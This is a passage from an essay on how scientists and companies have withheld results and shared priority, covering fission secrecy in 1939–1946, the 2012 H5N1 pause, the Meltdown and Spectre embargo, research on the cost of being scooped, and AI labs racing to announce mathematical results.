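Joliot's group answered that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late". A news service had reported on 24 February that physicists in Washington had already seen neutrons from uranium. This was a misunderstanding, because the Washington group had seen only a few neutrons released seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled to explain, but Joliot replied that he would publish. On 22 April, *Nature* printed his group's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure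 is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

The news report was probably more of an excuse than a reason. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributed the refusal to an American paper submitted before everyone had joined the pact. Weart, who had Joliot's papers and interviews with Kowarski, found several other motives. Joliot believed in open science. His group thought a bomb was many years away and cared more about nuclear power. They might not get the money to develop it if others made the discoveries first. They also doubted that papers circulating privately in four countries would stay out of German hands.

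Szilard's plan would have recorded the group's priority, but it could not have dealt with most of these objections. The French did not trust the plan even to protect their credit, because they could not believe that every laboratory would obey an unprecedented agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written. They also overestimated the competition, assuming that physicists everywhere were trying to detect these neutrons when only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. A broker whom both laboratories trusted could have corrected that assumption.

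### Dates kept for after the war

Szilard continued to withhold what he could. In February 1940 he finished a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and sent it to the *Physical Review*, asking the journal not to print it until further notice. He also suggested to the government's uranium committee that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves should receive extra pay for not publishing. A recorded submission date helped young physicists less, because they needed jobs before anyone would read their papers.

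That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. It absorbs very few, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, had begun to doubt the case for openness and asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. Later that year German physicists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it, and turned to heavy water, which they never managed to get enough of. If the American figure had been published, it might have led them to check their own.

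On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had made neptunium, which decays into another element, later named plutonium, that can fuel a bomb. They had not seen the connection with fission, and nobody had told them to be careful. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun to set up a better system. As a member of a division of the National Research Council, an American scientific body, he started writing to journal editors in early June. An editor who was unsure whether to print a paper on uranium would send a copy to Breit, who circulated it to a small committee of physicists and then told the editor whether to print it. A few researchers who needed a withheld paper could still read it. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually,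 with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Smyth stressed that the scheme was voluntary and called it very successful.

In 1940, editors and physicists accepted much the same arrangement that Joliot had refused a year earlier. The terms were slightly better, since one committee now dealt with all the journals, but the war was a much bigger change. German troops were pursuing what was left of the French army. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Breit also needed the agreement of physicists in only one country, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out.

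The first paper on plutonium went through this system. The chemist Glenn Seaborg recalled in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that his group at Berkeley began the experiment on 14 December 1940 and soon suspected that it had made element 94. Seaborg, McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl sent a short letter to the *Physical Review*, which received it on 28 January 1941. The group had chemical proof by late February. In March, Seaborg, Kennedy and Wahl submitted a second letter to confirm the first, and the journal held both.

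Five years later it was unclear who could release the withheld papers. In March 1946 Tate sent the president of the American Physical Society a list of 18 papers and letters and gave him a chance to stop their publication. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes the correspondence. The president thought more delay would only hold up research, but he was nervous about what he called "spy scare hysteria" and suggested getting another opinion. The physicist Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's work on declassification, replied that a paper belonged to its author and that Tate had no legal duty to ask anyone. He still advised Tate to be prudent and ask one more official, but it is not known whether Tate did.

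Both letters appeared in the April 1946 issue. The first, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), carried a note that the journal had received it on the date shown but that it "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". This let readers date the claim to January 1941. Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

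This was a fairly easy test of the arrangement. The war had stopped any likely rival from publishing too, and the American government revealed plutonium's existence in August 1945, so nobody could have scooped the Berkeley chemists in the meantime. In peacetime, a chemist elsewhere might have published in 1942 and become famous for the discovery long before anyone saw the Berkeley group's earlier date.

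Physicists' silence may not have changed the course of the war. MIRI, an institute that studies risks from AI, judged in *New report* (2015) that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

### Sixty days for bird flu

By 2011 two rival teams had created forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. One, led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, submitted its paper to *Science*. The other, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, submitted to *Nature*. On 20 December, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012), the US government followed the advice of a panel of science and security experts and asked both journals to print only the main conclusions,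 leaving out details that would let others repeat the work. The journals were willing if there was a way to share the details with scientists who needed them.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work so that governments and the public could discuss it. *Science* and *Nature* published their letter the same day. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the 39 signatories agreed not to do experiments likely to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, or any experiments with live viruses already known to do so. The US National Institutes of Health, which had paid for both studies, said it would observe the pause too.

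Paul Keim, the head of the government's advisory panel, had promoted the pause together with the two rivals. Fouchier said that another flu scientist, Adolfo García-Sastre, had helped him and Kawaoka start the letter. Fouchier also admitted that they had worried the government would stop the research, and said, "It's a pity that it has come to this." The pause was therefore partly a way to avoid a government halt, though that doesn't make it less useful. Michael Osterholm, a member of the panel, praised the pause but doubted that anyone could agree on an international plan in 60 days.

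Because both teams paused, neither could get ahead on the next experiment while the other was out of the laboratory. Many of the field's leading researchers had also signed the letter, so a third team was less likely to overtake them both. But the rivals did not agree to share data or credit, and their letter did not address when either paper would appear. Each team had submitted its paper before the pause began, and the public already knew that both had a result. They were giving up some follow-up work, which is a smaller sacrifice than withholding a discovery that nobody has heard of.

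In March the American panel reversed its advice and supported publishing both papers. But the Dutch government required an export permit before anyone could send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. Kawaoka faced no such restriction. Science News' *Designer Flu* reports that he could present his results in full at a Royal Society meeting in London, while Fouchier had to leave out important details.

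*Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reported that the Dutch government approved Fouchier's permit on 27 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in the third week of June. The pause did not cover publication, so *Nature* had made no promise to wait. MDedge noted that by the time Fouchier's paper came out, people already knew and had widely discussed much of what was in both papers. This probably limited what he lost by coming second, but it also suggests that the months of debate about keeping the details secret achieved little.

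The pause lasted far longer than 60 days. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka noted in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) that governments had come to different conclusions about laboratory safety. Canada had decided that such viruses needed the highest level of containment, while Dutch advisers still thought the level below it, with extra precautions, was adequate. The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, although Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues admitted in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that some countries had not quite met its aims.

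### How security researchers keep a secret

Computer security researchers find dangerous flaws so often that they have a routine for handling them, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who discovers a flaw tells the manufacturer privately. The manufacturer prepares a repair, usually a software patch, and the two agree on an embargo until it is ready. Then both publish, and the announcement normally names the finder. Finders often set a deadline, because a company has little reason to hurry if it can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

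The routine becomes harder when a flaw affects many companies. According to CyberScoop, enough of them have to know about the flaw to fix it, but each additional company told makes a leak more likely. An outside coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, can help decide whom to tell.

In coordinated disclosure, rival teams that have found the same flaw both report it to the manufacturer, which can see that their results match and put them in touch. The teams therefore don't have to find each other or reveal anything to a competitor.

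In late April 2017, Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, began reading Intel's processor manuals. He found that a common technique for speeding up processors let programs read passwords and other data they should not be able to see. According to Horn (2018), he reported what he had found to the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June. The problem turned out to be a group of related flaws, which their finders later named Meltdown and Spectre. Nearly every computer and smartphone had at least one of them.

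### Several teams, one flaw

Anders Fogh, a German security consultant, had also come close to discovering Meltdown. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), he compares research on processors to mapping unknown territory, where everyone starts from the same published map and sees the same blank spots at its edge. By the end of 2016, he writes, other discoveries surrounded Meltdown "on all sides". He and Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology in Austria had already reached the same results several times, and after a few of these collisions they began to work together. In March 2017 Fogh suggested to Gruss's group that they look for something like Meltdown, but the group was busy and sceptical. He tried alone, failed, and described the attempt on his blog in July.

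The Graz group had meanwhile published a defence against a milder kind of attack, and then noticed that large companies were putting great effort into adding it to Linux, a widely used operating system. Michael Schwarz, a member of the group, told the Taipei Times (2018) that there seemed to be only one explanation, which was that the companies were secretly trying to block a much worse attack. Following this clue, the group built the attack one weekend in early December and used it to read private data from Gruss's own computer.

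When the group contacted Intel, it learned that others had found the flaws too, including Paul Kocher, an independent researcher, and the German company Cyberus Technology. Gruss says that the three groups joined forces in mid-December to write two papers, one on each flaw (Busvine, 2018, *Meet the researcher who hacked his own computer and discovered Meltdown flaw*). On their website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, they thank Intel for "connecting all involved researchers".

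Horn had worked separately. He told a conference in January that he had heard nothing from Intel for months, until it called in early December to say that others had reported the same flaws. A Google spokesman said that Horn's team had been in regular contact with Intel (Davies, 2018, *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History*). Intel was an effective broker but not a neutral one, since it had made many of the faulty chips and had good reason to want more time.

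### A week short

The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, just over seven months after Horn's report. ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* gives Google's usual notice period as 90 days, but nobody could have repaired so many systems in that time.

Linux developers work in public, so anyone could watch them prepare the patches. One observer, quoted by Willison (2018), said the changes looked like a security patch "being readied under pressure from a deadline". On 2 January the technology website The Register published a story about the flaws. The news spread widely the next day, and Intel dropped the embargo. Cyberus Technology says it kept to the embargo until then.

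The early end to the secrecy was inconvenient, but companies had used the preceding months to prepare fixes. Microsoft, Google and Amazon had already protected many of their cloud customers, who were especially exposed because they rent space on shared computers. By 9 January Microsoft had patches for 41 of the 45 versions of Windows it supported, according to *When Performance Is Pursued Above All* in Communications of the ACM. Spectre was harder to repair, and still would have been on the planned disclosure date.

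### How the finders shared the credit

The finders' website credits three teams with independently discovering Meltdown and two people with discovering Spectre, and lists Horn first for both. His Project Zero post gives the date of his report in its opening lines and names ten other people who reported the flaws before they became public. Davies writes that most of the credit went to Horn, which seems fair because he had reported the flaws six months before the Graz group and, as Gruss said, had worked "from scratch". His report to the chip makers preserved his priority much as the *Physical Review*'s record had preserved Seaborg's.

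*Meltdown* also credited more people over time. The first version, which appeared in January 2018, had ten authors. The version that Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues presented at a conference that August had twelve, with Horn and Fogh added. Fogh had never got the attack to work, but his blog had helped inspire some of those who did.

Giorgi Maisuradze and Christian Rossow of Saarland University in Germany did less well. They had submitted a paper on closely related attacks to a conference in October 2017, but Horn's post did not name them. When they released the paper in January as *Speculose* (2018), they added a disclaimer that they had worked independently and that their experiments predated the announcement. They could cite their submission date as evidence, but by then the flaws already had names, logos and famous discoverers. If they had posted the paper online in October, as many computer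 scientists do, they could have ended the embargo without knowing it existed.

### The companies that heard last

Smaller companies complained that the embargo had protected their largest competitors first. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, said that others had had "a six-month head start" while his own staff were "scrambling". The head of another small provider, Atlantic.net, told All About Circuits that Google, Amazon and Intel had known since about June and that most others probably heard just after Christmas. Google's position was especially awkward because its researcher had found the flaws and its cloud business benefited from the early warning.

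Governments were also unhappy. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Intel told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba about the flaws before it told the US government. A former National Security Agency employee thought Beijing almost certainly knew what Intel had told its Chinese partners, because the authorities there routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba called the separate suggestion that it might have shared the information with the Chinese government "speculative and baseless". Intel said it had planned to brief the US government before 9 January but that the news broke first. That is a weak defence, because Intel had known about the flaws for seven months and was leaving the briefing to the last week.

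At a Senate hearing in July, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had contacted the government before the flaws became public and that no company had asked CERT/CC to help coordinate, MeriTalk reported. As a result, US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, learned of the flaws from the news and at first advised that the only cure for Spectre was to replace the processor. It later recommended patches instead. An outside coordinator might also have chosen which companies to warn by how many people each could protect, rather than by how important a customer each was.

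### What the waiting was for

During the processor embargo, the companies could remove much of the danger by writing patches. Once customers had installed them, the secret was worth less to an attacker, so everyone could see why the embargo should end and roughly when. Much of the danger from the cryptographic weaknesses that two AI developers announced together in December 2026 can also be removed, because newer standards can replace the affected methods. The American physicists had no such fix for uranium, so their silence, which kept Germany from learning what they knew, had no natural end until the war was over. The flu researchers gave governments time to write safety rules, which could make an accident less likely but could not make the virus harmless.

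Withholding a result when no fix is coming also gets harder over time, because more people reach the same result. In June 2017 only Horn had reported the processor flaws, but by December at least four groups had, not counting the pair at Saarland. In 1939 only two laboratories had the decisive result, and one refusal still defeated the plan.

Protected credit seems to have helped researchers wait, but rarely to have persuaded them to. Joliot turned down an offer that would have recorded his priority, and American physicists accepted a similar one once they feared Germany enough. Fouchier and Kawaoka already had papers with journals when they paused. Credit probably matters most in computer security, where researchers build careers on being named in joint announcements and will need the companies' cooperation again.

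The people who can repair the harm from a discovery also need to know about it, and they usually far outnumber the people who made it. Cantrill had a good case for being told about Meltdown and Spectre, but so did every other small cloud company, and an embargo that included them all might not have lasted until Christmas.

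## What being first is worth, and when a tie helps, 1987 to 2025

The physicists, flu researchers and security experts who withheld results could only guess how much credit they would lose if a rival published first. Economists have since tried to measure the loss. An arranged tie can calm a race only if that loss is large enough to make teams hurry. If the second team already gets nearly half the credit, agreeing to share it equally changes little.

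### Credit as a form of pay

In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985; published as a book chapter in 1987), Dasgupta and David treated priority as a way to reward scientists. They contrasted scientists, who add to a stock of public knowledge, with technologists, who care about the private income a discovery can bring. A technologist can profit from a secret, but a scientist usually has to publish to get any credit. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) also described priority as an incentive to disclose.

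This doesn't explain why the second team gets so much less than the first. *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) offered a reason that *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) describes as a problem of verification. Once Lyon has published, Osaka cannot prove that it would have finished without reading Lyon's paper. Readers may want to reward independent work, but they can't tell it from imitation. An arranged tie helps because if an editor has both papers before either is public, neither team can have copied the other's published version.

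The reward that makes scientists publish can also make them publish too soon. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models two researchers who each have a breakthrough in private and then decide how long to work on it before publishing. More time improves the idea but gives the other researcher a chance to publish first and, in the model, take all the credit.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, extended this model by letting the second team keep some of the credit and letting scientists choose which problems to work on. A scientist who spends time m on a project expects a reward of

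P × Q(m) × e^(−rm) × [π × a + (1 − π) × b]

Here P is the project's potential, the credit it would bring if done perfectly, and Q(m) is the fraction of that potential the scientist achieves in time m. The factor e^(−rm) discounts later rewards. The chance of finishing first is π, and a and b are the weights on credit for first and second place. Working longer raises Q(m) but lowers π, which reduces expected credit more when a is much larger than b. Scientists therefore stop sooner when first place earns much more credit than second, when a rival is likely to exist, or when rivals tend to start at about the same time. Since promising problems attract more rivals, the model predicts that scientists will rush most on the most important problems.

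### Two teams and four weeks

A simpler example shows how large the first team's share must be before teams rush. Suppose teams in Lyon and Osaka have the same result, worth 100 units of credit. Each team's result has a 0.7 probability of being right if released now, and 0.95 after four more weeks of checking. The teams' errors are independent, and a wrong result earns nothing. If only one team is right, it gets all the credit. If both are right, they get 50 each if they publish together; otherwise, the first to publish gets a share s and the other gets the rest.

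If both teams wait, they are both right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and Lyon alone is right with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Lyon can expect 0.9025 × 50 + 0.0475 × 100, or 49.9 units. If both teams rush, the same calculation gives 45.5 units.

If Lyon rushes while Osaka waits, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, Lyon alone with probability 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and Osaka alone with probability 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. Lyon therefore expects 66.5s + 3.5 units, and Osaka expects 66.5(1 − s) + 28.5.

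| What the teams do | Lyon's expected credit if s = 0.8 | Lyon's expected credit if s = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Both rush | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Lyon rushes, Osaka waits | 56.7 | 40.1 |
| Lyon waits, Osaka rushes | 41.8 | 58.4 |

When the first team gets 80 per cent, Lyon and Osaka each do better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both rush and get 45.5 units each, although they would have got 49.9 each if both had waited. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, unlike the game Casadevall and Fang described. It is also bad for everyone else, because the chance that at least one team publishes an error rises from about 10 per cent to 51 per cent.

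A pact to wait four weeks and publish together would bring each team 4.4 more units than rushing. But a team that broke the pact while its rival kept it would gain 6.8 units. The pact therefore needs either an editor who can hold both papers or a penalty of more than 6.8 units, and the cold fusion agreement had neither.

When the first team gets only 55 per cent, a team does worse by rushing than by waiting, so both teams wait without any pact. A team that rushes against a patient rival gets 40.1 units and the rival gets 58.4, because the rushing team gives up a lot of accuracy for a small bonus.

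If Osaka waits, Lyon should wait too when 49.9 > 66.5s + 3.5, that is, when s is below about 0.70. If Osaka rushes, Lyon should wait when 66.5(1 − s) + 28.5 > 45.5, that is, when s is below about 0.74. So both teams wait when s is below 0.70, and both rush when it is above 0.74.

Between these thresholds, each team does best by doing the opposite of the other. With s at 0.72, Lyon gets 51.4 units by rushing against a patient Osaka and 49.9 by waiting. Against a hasty Osaka, it gets 45.5 by rushing and 47.1 by waiting. Waiting is better against a hasty rival because that rival is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and each error leaves all the credit to the careful team. One team will tend to rush while the other checks, and each would prefer to be the one that rushes. A pact would help the team that would otherwise wait, but the other would lose 1.5 units.

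This assumes each team knows it has a rival. A team with no rival would expect 95 units by waiting and 70 by rushing, so any doubt that a rival exists makes waiting more attractive. Even if first place brings 80 per cent of the credit, Lyon gains by rushing against a rival that waits only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that the rival exists. Telephoning the rival to propose a tie removes that doubt, which is one reason the call can backfire.

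### What losing a race costs

Hill and Stein set out to measure s in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by firing X-rays at protein crystals. Two teams that solve the same protein should get the same answer, so it is easy to tell when they have been racing. Almost all journals require authors to put the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish.

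The archive records when a team deposits a structure but hides it until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, or for a year if no paper appears. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team deposited a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public, so both teams had finished without seeing the other's work. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

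One race was over the structure of a pair of linked proteins involved in clearing toxins. A team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and published in *Science* in June. Leiden's paper came out two months later in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, a much less prominent journal, and noted that the two structures were essentially identical. Over five years Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's 39.

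On average, losing a race did limited harm. About 88 per cent of winning projects led to a paper, and losing reduced the chance by only 2.6 percentage points. Losers were 20 per cent less likely to publish in one of the field's ten leading journals. Their papers received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years, so winners got 56 per cent of the pair's citations and losers 44.

The order of finish seems to have depended largely on luck, rather than on winners being better scientists who would have received more citations anyway. Winners were more likely to come from one of the world's top 50 universities (28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent of losers), but the estimates hardly changed when Hill and Stein allowed for this and many other differences. The two sides' structures were also about equally good.

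Editors account for most of the citation penalty for losing a race. When both teams published in ranked journals, the loser's paper got 16 per cent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 per cent once Hill and Stein controlled for journal. Readers apparently cared much less than editors about who came first. This is encouraging for back-to-back papers, since an editor who publishes both together gives them the same journal and date.

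The citation gap also depended on the delay. Papers released within a month of each other showed no difference in citations, while a losing paper released eight months after the winner got about half as many. Some of the slowest teams may have had problems with their projects, so the delay itself may not explain the whole difference.

Losing a race affects more than citations to the two competing papers. In the five years after a race, scientists on losing teams received 20 per cent fewer citations to their other new work than scientists on winning teams. Among those with seven years or less of publishing experience, the difference was 34 per cent, and those who lost were also less likely to keep publishing. Young scientists therefore have the most to gain from a tie, although senior scientists usually negotiate it.

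Reputation made a bigger difference than priority when a well-known laboratory raced an obscure one. A well-known laboratory that finished first got 65 per cent of the citations, while an obscure one that finished first got only 46 per cent. Hill and Stein found no sign that the well-known laboratories had produced better structures. A shared date would therefore probably not have given these pairs equal credit, as it did not for Darwin and Wallace.

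### What scientists expect to lose

In 2019 Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a promising project and that a competitor then published the same result in *Science*. The 822 respondents expected, on average, to get 41 citations for every 100 their competitor received, which would give the winner 71 per cent of the two papers' citations. In real races the winner received 56 per cent, and in those most like the imagined one, about 54 per cent.

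They were just as pessimistic about the other risks. They put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 per cent. The actual rate in the archive's records was 3 per cent, or 8 per cent among the most similar projects. They also put their chance of publishing after being beaten at 67 per cent, but 85 per cent of those who were beaten still published.

Only 9 per cent of the scientists Hill and Stein contacted replied, and people who had lost a race or feared losing one may have been more likely to reply. Some may also have counted a rival's paper on a related question as a scoop, while the archive covers only races over nearly the same protein. The difference in expected citations is harder to explain away, because the survey question described a single competitor with the same result.

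### Competition and the quality of the work

The archive also shows whether competition leads to worse science. Each structure comes with standard measures of how detailed the data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. Authors cannot easily manipulate these measures, which assess the quality of the work, not the importance of the protein.

For *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein predicted how much attention each of about 20,000 newly solved proteins would attract, using only what scientists knew about it beforehand. The promising proteins, those near the top of this ranking, were over 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. Teams spent about two and a half months less on them after collecting the data, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The same senior scientists did worse work on their promising proteins than on their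 other ones, so the difference isn't just due to careless people choosing popular problems.

Promising proteins might also be harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, large publicly funded teams whose job is to fill gaps in the archive. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have much less reason to care about priority. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply. Quality fell by an extra 0.4 standard deviations at ordinary laboratories, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They consider this a conservative estimate, since the structural genomics groups may have felt some competition too.

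Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they told some structural biologists that another team was probably working on the same project and others that nobody was. The first group said they would spend 11 months finishing the project, and the second group said 17. But the first group scored only 3.4 per cent lower on an index of the checks they said they would make, such as repeating key experiments. They may have expected to work faster without skipping many checks, or they may not have wanted to admit to skipping them. Hill and Stein asked scientists in ten fields, including structural biology, the same questions, and the 8,237 who completed the survey gave broadly similar answers.

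Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to grow new crystals and start again. On average it took 3.1 years for somebody to improve a structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost of such repeated work at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Even the lower figure is large for one field, but the higher one is hard to accept as a cost of racing because it counts every repeated structure, including those that were no better than the original.

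### The measured share in the example

If Lyon knew that the first team gets 56 per cent, it would do better to wait whether Osaka rushed or not. With Osaka waiting, Lyon would expect 49.9 units from waiting and 40.7 from rushing. The true share may be even closer to half, since the delay in the example is only four weeks. Even after eight months, the first team's share in the archive was about two-thirds, still below the threshold of 0.70. On these figures, Lyon and Osaka don't need a pact.

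The share scientists expected, 71 per cent, falls just inside the range where each team does the opposite of the other. If Lyon believed that figure, it would expect to gain 0.8 units by rushing against a patient rival, when it would actually lose about 9. Exaggerated fear could therefore lead teams to rush when the rewards do not justify it.

If so, telling scientists the true figures would take less effort than arranging a tie for every race, and Hill and Stein hope their results will ease the worry. Journals that promise to treat a scooped paper like any other may also reduce it, as long as authors believe them. A pact would still be useful to two teams that did not trust the averages, because an editor's definite promise is easier to believe than a statistic about other people's papers.

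However, there are at least two other explanations for the haste. One is that citations to a single paper leave out much of what scientists race for, such as jobs, grants and prizes, as well as what companies race for besides credit. If the team that publishes first gets 56 per cent of the citations but 80 per cent of everything else, a team that rushes may have judged the rewards correctly.

The example may also exaggerate how much a hasty team risks. If the early version had a 0.9 probability of being right, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.53, and a share of 56 per cent would be enough to make both teams rush. Each would lose little, getting 49.5 units instead of 49.9. If nobody discovered the errors, a team would gain by rushing whenever the first team got more than half.

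Structural biology is probably closer to these cases than to the original example. A blurry structure is seldom wrong, and the team that publishes it still gets the credit for being first. The harm falls mostly on later users, such as chemists who need a sharper structure to design a drug. Even a little extra credit for being first can therefore cause a lot of haste when the poor work mostly hurts other people.

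The experiment in *Race to the Bottom* cannot settle which explanation is right, because Hill and Stein varied the chance of having a rival but not the share of credit the rival would get. They could have told half the respondents about the 56–44 split before asking how long they would spend on the project. If those respondents had planned to take longer than the others, that would be good evidence that mistaken beliefs cause some of the haste.

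### The missing test of back-to-back papers

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether back-to-back publication reduces haste. Hill and Stein wanted a clear winner, so they excluded races in which an editor printed the two papers as companions or the structures came out less than two weeks apart. Their finding that near-ties share citations equally is therefore based on papers that appeared close together without any known agreement.

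The management scholar Michaël Bikard has studied papers that report the same discovery at about the same time. In *Idea Twins* (2020), which Hill and Stein discuss, he finds them by looking for pairs that later authors frequently cite together. He documents many such pairs, so scientists can clearly credit two teams with one finding over a long period, as they did with Temin and Baltimore.

But Bikard's method can't show how often this happens. If later authors cite only the winner, the pair never appears in his data, and neither does a project that the losing team abandoned. His pairs alone would therefore make credit seem more evenly shared than it usually is. The archive includes these cases too, so its 56–44 split is a better estimate of what a team can expect, at least in structural biology.

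The closest thing to a test of shared credit is a computer simulation by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. Simulated scientists choose how much data to collect before publishing, and the more successful strategies spread. When the first to publish gets a large reward, samples shrink and results become less reliable. A larger reward for second place reduces the damage, and so does making each new study harder to start. The simulation also suggests that faster journals could make matters worse by making quick, small studies more rewarding.

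These results support the logic of sharing credit, but simulated scientists respond to rewards exactly as programmed. Real scientists may not believe that a journal will protect them, or may want to be first for its own sake.

A real test would be difficult but possible. *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* announced in 2017 and 2018 that they would not penalise scooped papers, so economists could compare how the quality of structures sent to these journals changed after the announcements with how it changed at similar journals. Comparing companion papers with ordinary races would be less informative, because most teams would agree to publish together only after finishing the work.

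### Less effort and more claimants

The main argument against guaranteed ties is that people work hard to come first, and society benefits from their discoveries. Hill and Stein accept that strong competition probably encourages effort and may attract better scientists, but decline to say how much competition would be best. In the example, when both teams are right, coming first instead of second is worth 60 units if s is 0.8, 10 units if s is 0.55, and nothing if a tie is guaranteed.

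A guaranteed 50–50 tie would remove little of scientists' motivation if they knew that the split was 56–44, but much more if they work so hard because they think it is 71–29. Publishing the true figures may also reduce their effort somewhat, because it would correct that belief.

Guaranteeing a tie could also attract latecomers. A team that expects to come second would get 20 units of credit under an 80–20 split but 50 under a guaranteed tie, so it could justify spending much more on a race it had little hope of winning. If a third careful team joined on equal terms, the first two teams' expected credit would fall from 49.9 to 33.3 units each. The leading team might then do better by leaving the agreement and publishing alone.

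Some latecomers would also finish only because of the winner's work. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected their X-ray data but not deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams were more likely to use a known structure as a template for their own than teams that had already deposited. A journal that promised equal credit to everyone who finished within six months would reward some of this borrowing as independent discovery, the problem Dasgupta and David identified.

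The archive's deposit records could partly solve this problem. A deposit gives a team a dated record of finishing its structure, and no competitor can see the structure until its release. An agreement could cover only teams that deposited before the first publication. That would keep out imitators, but a team counting on a tie could still join the race early.

Losing a race early can also be useful to science. The teams that had not yet deposited took about 1.4 years longer to finish than those that had, but they were more likely to add other proteins to their papers and to write about how the protein worked as well as its shape. If they had been guaranteed equal credit for the original result, some would have had less reason to look for something new.

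Structural biologists once calmed races in a different way, which avoided several of these problems. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone. Growing crystals is the unpredictable part, so it helps to have several teams trying. Once one succeeds, the rest is more routine, and a second team adds less. According to *Race to the Bottom*, this custom let the successful team take its time without removing the reward for getting crystals first. But it depended on a small community that could enforce it. As the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, structural biologists stopped respecting each other's claims, and they now keep quiet about what they are working on.

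## AI companies race to announce mathematical results, July 2025 to November 2026

The AI companies competing to solve mathematical problems are a far smaller group than structural biologists ever were, but they have no custom of leaving a rival's problem alone. In September 2026, one of them solved a famous problem within days of hearing a rumour that a rival had solved it. The main competitors that autumn were OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A year earlier, OpenAI had quarrelled with Google DeepMind over when to announce a score in a contest for school students.

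### A request to wait at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which students from more than 100 countries try to solve six hard problems over two days. In July 2025, several AI companies gave their models the same problems as the students. The organisers did not want the companies to take attention away from the students. Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, said the IMO's board had asked it and other leading companies to hold back their results until 28 July, nine days after the closing ceremony.

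OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day of the ceremony. An experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had waited out of respect for the board's request and now had permission to publish. Harmonic waited until 28 July to announce its result.

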